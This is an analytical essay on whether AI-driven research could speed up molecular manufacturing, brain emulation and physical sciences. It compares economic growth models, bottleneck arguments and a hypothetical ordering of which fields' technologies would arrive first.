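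### Where AI could help build it

Quantum calculations can help chemists choose which tools to make. In the first tool, what happened to the carbon depended on which of two bonds broke. Blue and colleagues calculated bond strengths of 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, which were too close to predict the outcome. Replacing the germanium raised the first strength to 5.488, and the tool then never left its carbon behind. AI could search thousands of designs for similarly clear differences, but chemists would still have to make and test the best candidates.

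AI can also operate the microscope. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes an AI system that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee trained to push carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface. The system receives a reward when a molecule reaches its target, and learns which current, voltage and speed work best. It arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb in about 900 attempts over 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Each attempt took roughly a minute, and people still had to repair the microscope's tip occasionally.

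If every molecule had reached its place on the first attempt, the moves would have taken 37 minutes, so better control could make this work up to 40 times faster. Any further speedup would require a faster microscope or many probes working at once. Another problem in the CBN experiments is that each molecular tool changes when it reacts, so the researchers have to move to a fresh one. Biostasis lists reloading tools, working in parallel and building useful three-dimensional products among the problems still to solve.

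Drexler also suggested starting in water, where self-assembling molecules would form simple machines that help build more precise ones. Researchers can already fold DNA into planned shapes and design proteins with AI, but a molecular factory remains a distant goal (Ventura 2026, *Engines of Creation at 40*). Cells can make enormous numbers of copies of a protein at once, but proteins are soft and mostly work in water, so at some stage they would have to build the stiff, dry machines that Smalley thought impossible. Nobody has shown how to do that, and AI could not simulate the whole transition with today's methods because accurate quantum calculations cover too few atoms.

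### From a brain to a wiring diagram

People who want to emulate a brain have an advantage over Drexler, because the thing they want to build already exists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the behaviour. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one.

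To build an emulation, researchers have to record living neurons, map the connections between them, fit a model to both kinds of data and run it. A complete map of the connections is called a connectome. Progress varies enormously with the size of the brain:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | about 300 | complete | about half |
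| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, checking under way | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2%, partly checked | about 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007%, barely checked | tiny samples, in patients |

Researchers usually map a brain's wiring by preserving the dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or merges two, so people have to check the result. Checking one fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

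Checking used to make up most of the cost of mapping a mouse connectome. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and checking $7 billion to $21 billion, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Google's AI tool PATHFINDER has since cut the human work about 80-fold. If the cost fell in proportion, checking would cost about $90 million to $260 million, bringing the total to between $290 million and $560 million. These figures are rough, and Schons also cites a checking cost of about $1,000 per mouse neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain.

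Better tracing doesn't make the microscopes faster. The Wellcome estimate assumed 20 electron microscopes running for five years. A laboratory with 100 could finish in one year, so more money can shorten the imaging, though more thinking can't. Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. It swells the tissue with a polymer like the one in nappies until the connections between neurons are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It also lets researchers label individual proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. Schons thinks combining this method with automated tracing and coloured protein labels could deliver a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million.

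A human brain is about 2,400 times as large as a mouse's. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post whose author used Claude for many of the calculations, estimates that scanning a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years with the best demonstrated version of expansion microscopy. Combining this method with existing faster optics might reduce that to 16,000. A one-year scan would then need 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Preparing the tissue would take at least several weeks, no matter how many machines were available.

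Scanning also destroys the brain, so if researchers later discovered that they should have measured another protein, they could not measure it in the same brain. They would therefore want to complete at least one mouse brain first, and probably several.

### Wiring is not enough

The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* explains little by itself. Biologists published it in 1986, and a single chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Forty years later, models of the worm reproduce some of its movements, but nobody has a convincing emulation. The missing information is mostly how strongly each connection acts and how each neuron responds, which researchers usually learn by observing living neurons.

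A fruit fly model published in 2024 got further. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the complete wiring diagram to simulate how activity spreads through the brain when taste neurons receive sugar signals. The simulated activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. But most of the virtual brain was inactive, and the model could not fly or learn.

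Recording gets harder as brains get larger. Microscopes can image individual active neurons only to a depth of about a millimetre, because brain tissue scatters light, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Today's best mouse recordings measure a million neurons about 20 times a second, or about 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

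Some researchers propose learning the rules by which brain structure determines activity in small animals, then applying them to larger brains. One project has recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and then scanned the same brain. This took hundreds of attempts, and the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. AI could be very useful for finding the rules, but it needs many more matched recordings and scans, and nobody yet knows whether rules from a fish would hold for a human.

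Learning is even harder to model. A brain changes its connections over hours and days, and current methods detailed enough to show those changes destroy the tissue, so researchers can't look at the same connection twice. They could instead stimulate neurons grown in dishes and examine different ones at different times. The LessWrong post puts the cost at roughly $100 million for a million measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for 100 million. Nobody knows how many measurements the model would need. The neurons also take months to mature. Simulating their molecules instead would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement.

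Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120 of real-time speed. They had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation tested the computers more than it modeled a brain. According to an estimate in the LessWrong post, a detailed emulation running in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly to hold the connections in memory. Colossus 1 already had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in early 2025.

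### How uncertain the dates are

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or larval fish could arrive in three to eight years. A mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer than that. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many people instead of preserving one person's memories. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away.

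The LessWrong post gives a far shorter estimate because it assumes that superintelligent AI would remove every delay except the physical ones. If investors also spent about $10 billion on equipment, emulation might take six months at the very best and more realistically over a year. Schons doubts that gains from AI would multiply in this way, because the work has dozens of dependent steps and relies on skills that people learn in the lab.

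Six months seems too short, since it leaves almost no room for failure. The post assumes an optimistic two months for each round of building and testing. If the mouse stage took ten rounds instead of one, the extra rounds would add 18 months. Checking the result also takes time. To find out whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze for three months, researchers need to know what real mice remember after three months.

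The two technologies differ most in how much anyone knows about the steps:

| | Molecular manufacturing | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| First full result | a factory that builds a copy of itself | a running human brain model that behaves and learns like a person |
| One test | about a minute to move a molecule, much longer to build a new instrument | at least two months for a mouse trial |
| Missing data | which reactions work reliably | neuron activity and the rules of learning |
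| Missing equipment | tools that reload and probes that work in large numbers | thousands of fast microscopes |
| Approval | little for laboratory work | consent and ethics review for human tissue |

A forecaster can estimate how many microscopes a brain scan would need, and the main uncertainty is how much detail the model requires. For molecular manufacturing, nobody can yet list the machines needed to get from manipulating a few atoms on silicon to building a factory. If each generation of machines has to build the next, ten generations of one month each would take ten months, while 40 generations of six months each would take 20 years. Both scenarios are guesses, and Drexler's factory may never arrive if some essential reaction can't be made reliable.

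## Whether physical fields would speed up much at all

Forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from under a year of work by superintelligent AI to the second half of this century, largely because forecasters disagree about how much extra thinking would speed up physical work. People who study technology as a whole disagree about this too. Some expect AI to compress a century of progress into a decade, while others expect large gains in mathematics and software but modest ones elsewhere. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl write that economists are "far from a consensus" on how AI will affect growth. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

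### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the case for broad compression in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, using a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S*⁰·⁷⁵ ÷ *A*²·⁴

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent 0.75 is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's results, so a hundred times as many researchers speed up progress only about 30-fold. The exponent 2.4 reflects that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Once technology has doubled, keeping up the same growth rate takes about nine times as much research effort. Both values come from a study of the American economy from 1930 to 2015, in which 2.4 was an estimate and 0.75 an assumption.

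Research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, which in the model improves technology by 1.25 percent a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine compressing that improvement into a decade. In their scenario, effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, which makes progress ten times as fast. Effort must then grow by 40 percent a year, because ideas also get harder to find ten times as quickly. The total increase is about 620-fold. If effort grew steadily without the initial jump, it would have to end up higher, and they later round the requirement to 1,000-fold.

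Their conservative case begins when AI systems together match all human researchers. They assume that training runs can't get larger and that AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, but that algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power available to run AI doubles each year. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. Their model converts this growth into more than 300 years of progress.

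This apparently enormous margin depends on applying the equation far outside the data behind it. The economist Phil Trammell suggested a version in which progress depends on the logarithm of effort, because researchers eventually run out of work they can do in parallel. Ten million times as much effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is no longer clear in this version. Researchers have never increased their efforts by anything like that much, so we can't tell from history which version is right.

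AI systems could duplicate each other's work more or less than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication among researchers to a fall in their average ability as the profession expanded. Copies of an AI model would not get less able as their number grew. With no duplication, the requirement falls from 620-fold to about 290-fold.

On the other hand, copies of one model may all have the same ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of AI use in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, but the narrower range is what we would expect if AI steers people towards the same questions.

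### More thinking, more experiments or both

The basic equation treats thinking as the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version that adds physical inputs, such as laboratories and test equipment, with a weight of 0.7 on thinking and an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the physical inputs stay fixed, thinking has to grow about 10,000-fold instead of 620-fold, which is still far less than 10 million-fold.

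The result is very different at a lower elasticity. The table shows how much physical inputs would have to grow over the decade for total effort to rise 600-fold if thinking grew 10 million-fold. These calculations use MacAskill and Moorhouse's weights but are not theirs. The United States spends roughly 3.5 percent of its output on research, and about 30 percent of that goes on things other than labour, so the last column starts from 1 percent of output.

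| Elasticity | Growth in physical inputs | Doubling time | Final cost, as a share of today's American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180-fold | 1.3 years | 180% |
| 0.7 | 37-fold | 1.9 years | 37% |
| 0.8 | 6-fold | 3.8 years | 6% |
| 0.9 or more | none needed | – | 1% |

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimated values between 0.7 and 0.8 for research equipment. At 0.8, a country could pay for the extra laboratories without an industrial explosion. At 0.5, which Benjamin Jones prefers, research equipment alone would cost more than everything the country now produces. A century of progress in a decade would then need robots and factories that multiplied very quickly, or much cheaper experiments.

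MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both investment and better experiments. If experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best ones and analysing the results. People whose office jobs had disappeared could run more experiments under AI direction until robots took over. AIs could reanalyse old data and know many fields well enough to notice when one had already solved another's problem.

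They also expect simulations to replace physical experiments in some fields, including materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. The evidence for this is mixed. In materials science they cite MatterGen, where simulation narrowed the search, but chemists still had to make the best-known material it suggested to find out how stiff it was.

### Redesigning slow experiments

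Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more faith in reasoning. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about superintelligence, they concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't develop technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for results. But they argue that such minds would notice that waiting was slowing them down and look for ways to avoid it.

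Automated researchers might find the answer in existing data, or run several experiments at once and work out each one's effect from the combined results. They might order one bacterium with the genes to make a hundred drugs, instead of ordering the drugs themselves from a laboratory. They could also design a device that works whichever of their ten best guesses is right, and skip the test to find out which one is.

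Another suggestion is to replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If 25 independent tests are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But this works only if the tests are wrong for different reasons. If a drug helps mice and not people, 25 mouse studies may all give the same wrong answer. This is why Scannell and colleagues emphasize how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients.

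Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as a historical example. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they mapped it at least 5.5 times as fast in those two years as in the previous 11.

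This is good evidence that people can speed up a slow physical process once they concentrate on it, but weaker evidence that thinking alone can do so. The faster methods needed new machines, and the whole project took 13 years instead of 15, a speed-up of only 1.15x. Sequencing is also unusually easy to speed up, because laboratories can read different stretches of DNA at the same time and find out quickly whether a new machine reads them correctly.

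Their other main example is Albert Einstein's theory of general relativity. Astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919 by measuring how far the sun's gravity bent starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for this test, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

Einstein's work supports them in part. In 1911 he predicted half the correct bending of starlight, and in 1915 he doubled the figure by improving his theory, without any new measurement of the bending. But the 1911 prediction also shows that an exceptional thinker can publish a wrong number before the theory is finished. Gravity also follows a few equations that apply everywhere, so old data on Mercury could test a new theory of it, but no old data show what a new molecule will do to a patient's brain after four years.

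Engineers already think harder when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers constantly run code that doesn't quite work, while the designers of a space probe try to get everything right before launch. The designers also fill the probe with instruments that people can control from Earth, so that testing a new idea doesn't require a new probe. Today's scientists may run many experiments partly because researchers' time is expensive too. If thinking became nearly free, they could probably learn the same things from fewer experiments, though nobody knows how many fewer.

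### Whether mathematics can stand in for medicine

MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer the worry about slow experiments. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine the overall rate. In their view, a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology advanced far enough.

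This is true of a simple average. If one field in ten advanced by 1,000 years and the others not at all, the average advance would be 100 years. But their equation measures the economy's productivity, or how much it can produce from given amounts of labour and capital. A field affects productivity only to the extent that it helps to make things people pay for.

A calculation by Jones and Tonetti shows how little one digital field might add by itself. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by:

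(1 / (1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ)

Here *s* is the share of output that now goes on those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so infinitely good software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by about 0.9 percent if σ is 0.3. Mathematics is a much smaller part of the economy, so to raise productivity 3.5-fold, mathematicians would have to make other industries far more productive. A famous theorem may not do that, and the 3SUM result, for example, saves almost no computing.

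MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote. An industry can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive, as farming did, so average progress across industries doesn't translate directly into productivity.

Their own list of the past century's achievements includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems and game theory alongside penicillin, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb. A million fast thinkers in 1925 might have produced the theorems within months, but they would still have had to grow the mould, build the engines and enrich the uranium.

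Productivity is also a poor measure of medical progress. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) observes that people discuss AI's effect on jobs and output far more than its possible health benefits. A cheap pill that prevented dementia might reduce measured output, because families would spend less on care homes. Many new medicines could therefore arrive while the economy grows slowly, and very few might arrive even in a decade that saw a century of progress.

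### Growth limited by what is hard to improve

Economists who expect slower change often start from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Aghion, Jones and Jones accept that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and cause explosive growth. But they argue that the activities that are hardest to improve limit growth, however good machines become at the rest.

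In their model, firms need many kinds of task, and one kind can't easily replace another. When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the tasks that remain. Output per person eventually grows at a rate equal to the share of remaining tasks that firms automate each year, divided by 1 − σ. If σ is 0.5 and firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, that rate is about 2 percent a year. Growth never accelerates, even though machines end up doing almost every task. It can explode only if AI automates tasks much faster or takes over all of them.

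Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 version adds numbers from American history. They call the slowest tasks "weak links" and set σ to 0.3. They estimated how much firms had automated by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share of each task machines did in past years. By this estimate, the automated share in private business as a whole rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They also estimate that machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

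They put cognitive work at a third of output. If infinitely productive machines did all of it, the economy would produce less than 20 percent more. The gain is very sensitive to σ. It would be 50 percent if σ were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

They then let automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. The results depend on how fast machines improve:

| Assumption | Growth | Income |
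|---|---|---|
| Machines keep improving at their historical rate | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 13% above trend in 2060 |
| All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry | nearly 10% a year by 2040 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The infinite income is a mathematical result, not a literal forecast. In slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Charles Jones raised the fast case to 13 percent growth by 2040. He thinks growth could explode, but slowly, and points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop, counting from a 2005 robot race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

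Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic" measurement. If the measurement overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points. They also calculate how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other, and growth explodes if this number is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow case, just below that threshold, and 2.06 in the fast one. By their approximate formula, raising only σ, from 0.3 to 0.5, would lift the slow case to about 1.3, though the explosion could still take a long time to begin.

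A bigger limitation of their model as evidence about automated research is that it uses a single process of automation for producing both goods and ideas. It therefore can't represent the situation most forecasts of rapid compression describe, in which machines take over research years before they take over plumbing and nursing.

Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that the tasks AI can't improve hold back the rest of research, but his formula still allows a large speed-up. In it, people account for about two thirds of research costs and equipment for the rest. Suppose infinitely productive AI and robots did every human task, while equipment was no better than today's. If laboratories then spent their whole budget on equipment, research would go 9 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5. This is close to the tenfold pace needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, at least until ideas become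 harder to find. If laboratories could not move the money, research would go only 3 times as fast.

### Slow adoption and broad automation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a sceptical conclusion without a growth model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat advances in AI methods, the useful products people build with them, and wide adoption as separate steps, and they expect the economic effects to take decades. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about 40 years.

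Much of their argument is about adoption, so it has little bearing on when a technology first works. A factory owner's reluctance to rebuild, for example, would not delay the first room-temperature superconductor. But they also expect slow development wherever AI has to learn from real-world experience and mistakes are dangerous. Companies could not let self-driving cars learn by crashing, and doctors could not let an AI system learn medicine by experimenting freely on patients.

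Ege Erdil is a different kind of sceptic, since he also co-wrote a paper on how AI could cause explosive growth. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI with Matthew Barnett, he argues that the growth would come mainly from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy. He says that research has contributed less to past growth than many people assume, and that researchers do much besides abstract reasoning, such as handling equipment, managing projects and learning from colleagues. An AI system that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so Erdil doubts that research would speed up greatly while the rest of the economy stayed the same.

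Erdil's argument is strong for laboratory sciences but weaker for mathematics, where AI has already produced major results without being able to do most jobs. If the argument is right, physical fields would speed up when robots and AI became widely useful, and until then extra computer-based researchers would achieve little.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different result by modeling how progress in one field speeds up progress in others. Better software can improve chip design, for instance, and better chips can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

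An invented example shows why the links between fields matter. Suppose that a 10 percent improvement in software leads to further improvements of 8 percent in software and 5 percent in hardware, while a 10 percent improvement in hardware leads to further improvements of 2 percent in hardware and 5 percent in software. Without the links, both fields would slow down, with software gains falling from 10 percent to 8, then 6.4. With them, initial gains of 10 percent in each field lead to gains of 13 percent in software and 7 percent in hardware, then 13.9 and 7.9, then 15.1 and 8.5, so progress in both fields keeps accelerating after the initial drop in hardware gains.

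In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all of software research but only 5 percent of research tasks in other fields. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years. Adding bottlenecks does not prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

This doesn't contradict the weak-link models as much as it seems to. In the formula from Aghion, Jones and Jones, if σ is 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year (the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti use) produces growth of about 2.4 percent. Automating 30 percent a year would produce growth of about 43 percent with the same bottlenecks. The result for software is also little evidence about any particular laboratory science, because a few fields can make a simulated economy grow explosively, just as they can raise an average.

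### Where the two sides differ

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups mainly to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Most optimists accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree with economists about how long people will remain the bottleneck.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to one of Charles Jones's talks, attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. The blogger expects this around 2030 and expects the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones's slow case implies that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later. Once robots can do the remaining tasks, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks hardly matters, and energy becomes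 a more likely limit.

The blogger thinks robots now mainly need more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware engineering, not new insights. Jones and Tonetti instead extend a trend from the past 70 years, when each machine did a narrow range of tasks. Their data can't show how quickly a general-purpose robot would spread from one task to the next, and the optimists have no such robot to measure. The humanoid robots now being tested in factories still do only a few kinds of work.

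If robots arrived early, that would settle much of the argument about materials, chips and power plants, because robots could build and run more laboratories and factories. It would settle less about medicine. Neither MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation nor Jones and Tonetti's contains a term for waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that fixed lags of a few years would delay the century of progress but not cancel it. That is reasonable for a single lag at the start, but the lag recurs if each generation of treatments has to wait for the results of the last. An economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold during a single four-year Alzheimer's trial.

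## Whether the arrivals would follow a predictable order

If waiting holds back some fields more than others, the fields should spread out as thinking gets cheaper. Several forecasters have proposed versions of the same order:

1. mathematics and software
2. fields with large datasets or reliable simulators
3. laboratory sciences
4. medicine and heavy industry

DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that fields which need only computers are already moving first. No amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made, DeBardeleben writes, though better AI should also make experiments easier to choose and interpret.

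Tomašev and colleagues also expect formal and theoretical subjects to gain most at first, and give examples of tests that can't be hurried. A plant breeder testing a drought-resistant crop has to wait one or more growing seasons, and a particle physicist needs time on a machine that took years to build. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) predicts that computational fields will automate first and that others will follow as automated laboratories become more reliable. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, expects the physical parts of research to have advanced proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts.

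There is less agreement about the middle of the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse put computational biology near the front and drug development near the back, so one science can appear at both ends. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, which has few unexplained observations for AI to work on. DeBardeleben divides laboratory work by how standard it is, with self-driving laboratories suiting repeatable samples and procedures but doing much less for fieldwork, unique observations or large facilities. A chemist who mixes powders might therefore benefit years earlier than a geologist who needs rock from the sea floor.

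Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI research to follow mathematics within a couple of years. Mathematicians want new concepts more than a long list of settled conjectures, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work. A system that searches tirelessly without inventing much theory could therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. This is a good argument about the thinking in AI research, but it doesn't address the time needed for training runs.

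### The fastest field may not arrive first

The list ranks fields by how much they would speed up, not by which technologies would arrive first. The order of arrival also depends on how much work each technology still needs.

The table applies the project-time formula to four hypothetical technologies, using illustrative numbers. AI makes thinking 20 times as fast and halves the number of test rounds, except where only one is left. The time needed for each round, for construction and for permission stays the same. Permission time covers only the permissions developers need before the technology arrives, so for the drug it includes permission to start the last trial but not marketing approval.

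| Technology | Thinking left | Testing left | Construction | Permission | Total today | Total with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished drug | 6 months | 1 trial of 2 years | none | 6 months | 3 years | 2.5 years | 1.2x |
| Battery material | 8 years | 24 rounds of 3 months | 1 year | none | 15 years | 4.4 years | 3.4x |
| Distant software goal | 50 years | 120 rounds of 1 month | none | none | 60 years | 7.5 years | 8x |
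| New kind of reactor | 4 years | 2 rounds of 2 years | 6 years | 2 years | 16 years | 10.2 years | 1.6x |

The drug arrives first even though it speeds up least. The software goal speeds up most and overtakes the reactor, but still arrives third. It started 20 times as far away as the drug, so it would need a speed-up of about 24x to arrive first.

Even much faster thinking doesn't change this order. If AI made thinking 100 times as fast instead of 20, the software would still take 5.5 years, because five years of testing would remain. But if each software test took a week instead of a month, the software would arrive after 3.7 years, ahead of the battery material, even with thinking only 20 times as fast.

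The drug arrives early only if its trial succeeds. If the trial fails and the company must run another two-year trial of a similar drug, the first success comes after about five years. Together, one shorter test and one failed trial change the order to software, battery, drug, reactor, which matches the simple list. A forecaster who predicted this order could therefore have been right by luck.

Every large field has some projects that are almost finished, so the first arrivals would probably come from all of these fields. Suppose software and medicine each now produce one important technology a year, and automated research speeds up software tenfold and medicine 1.5-fold. Over two years, software would produce 20 and medicine three. The difference in speedup would affect how many technologies followed the first arrivals rather than which field produced the first one.

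Medicine's early arrivals are also the easiest to list in advance because, as Epoch AI points out, any drug approved by 2030 is already in development. Epoch AI inferred that AI was unlikely to contribute to a drug approved by then under current rules. Approval of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus discovered partly with machine learning, could prove that forecast wrong as early as 2027. The pill was already in trials when the forecast was published.

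### Remaining difficulty

A field's usual pace is a poor guide to how long one technology will take. Epoch AI observes that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work. Differences within a field can be just as large. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the mathematics problems in its October batch, even though mathematics is at the top of the list.

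In Jones's research model, past progress can also make the next advance easier or harder. The fastest field's lead could therefore grow if each advance provides tools for the next, or shrink if the easy ideas run out.

Better AI could even make some tests slower. Tomašev and colleagues warn that more personalised treatments would divide patients into smaller groups, which would make trials harder to fill. Suppose a drug suits only one patient in ten but works twice as well in that group as an ordinary drug does in everyone. By the usual sample-size formula, its trial would need a quarter as many people, but they would have to come from a tenth as many patients, so recruitment would take 2.5 times as long.

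### One field can unlock another

The simple order treats fields as if they progressed separately. Forethought suggests that some technologies may not speed up until robots and factories have begun to multiply, because until then researchers would lack the physical infrastructure to run enough experiments. Once that infrastructure exists, several slow fields could speed up together.

Capable robots could change the order in the table. With AI, the reactor's thinking, testing and permission take 4.2 years, and then construction begins. If capable robots existed by then and halved the construction time, the reactor would be ready after 7.2 years, slightly before the software goal. Nobody could predict this change from the reactor's own bottlenecks alone, because it depends on progress in robotics.

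Slow fields can also speed up fast ones. According to Forethought, an industrial explosion would greatly increase the supply of energy and computing power, so AI researchers who had run short of chips could speed up again. Advances in chips and software already speed each other up.

### New instruments and simulators

A field can move up the list if researchers find a faster way to test ideas. *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (Anandkumar, 2026) compares discovery to looking for a needle in a haystack. Anandkumar says AI that only suggests more ideas makes the haystack bigger, and argues that AI could help science most by reducing the need for physical experiments.

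In an example from DeBardeleben, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions for a material that must survive extreme conditions, and simulations reduce these to 40. The laboratory makes six of them but has enough instrument time to measure only two. Doubling the number of proposals would achieve almost nothing, but a more accurate simulator would give the laboratory better candidates to measure in the same instrument time.

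With AI, the battery material in the table still needs 12 rounds of testing. If a new simulator reduced these to two, the material would arrive after 1.9 years, before even the drug. But the simulator would have to be very good, because two rounds would leave little chance to correct its mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues argue that researchers should use simulations to filter ideas, not to replace real tests.

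New tools are hard to predict. People could see that cheaper DNA sequencing would be useful long before they knew which machine would provide it. Manso and colleagues suggest making prediction easier by modeling how the features of a problem, such as the amount of data and how far new cases differ from old ones, affect AI's advantage over other methods. Such a model could help identify the next fields where AI would replace slow simulations, but it probably wouldn't predict a new instrument.

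### Money and rules

Even in software, a technology may arrive late because few people were looking for it. Patel describes the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If one of the most valuable ideas in AI came that late, a technology's arrival date depends on how much attention it gets as well as how difficult it is.

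AI companies are spending heavily to speed up their own work. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. At $7,000 a day, one researcher would use about $1.75 million of AI in 250 working days. By comparison, the whole OpenBind project on drugs and proteins started with up to £8 million of public money. Companies have reason to invest where results come quickly, which reinforces the simple order. Governments can push the other way, as when they paid for COVID-19 vaccine doses before the trials had finished.

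Wages matter too. In Jones's model, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more work per dollar than a person. Robots might therefore take over laboratory work first where technicians are expensive, even if the same robots are available everywhere.

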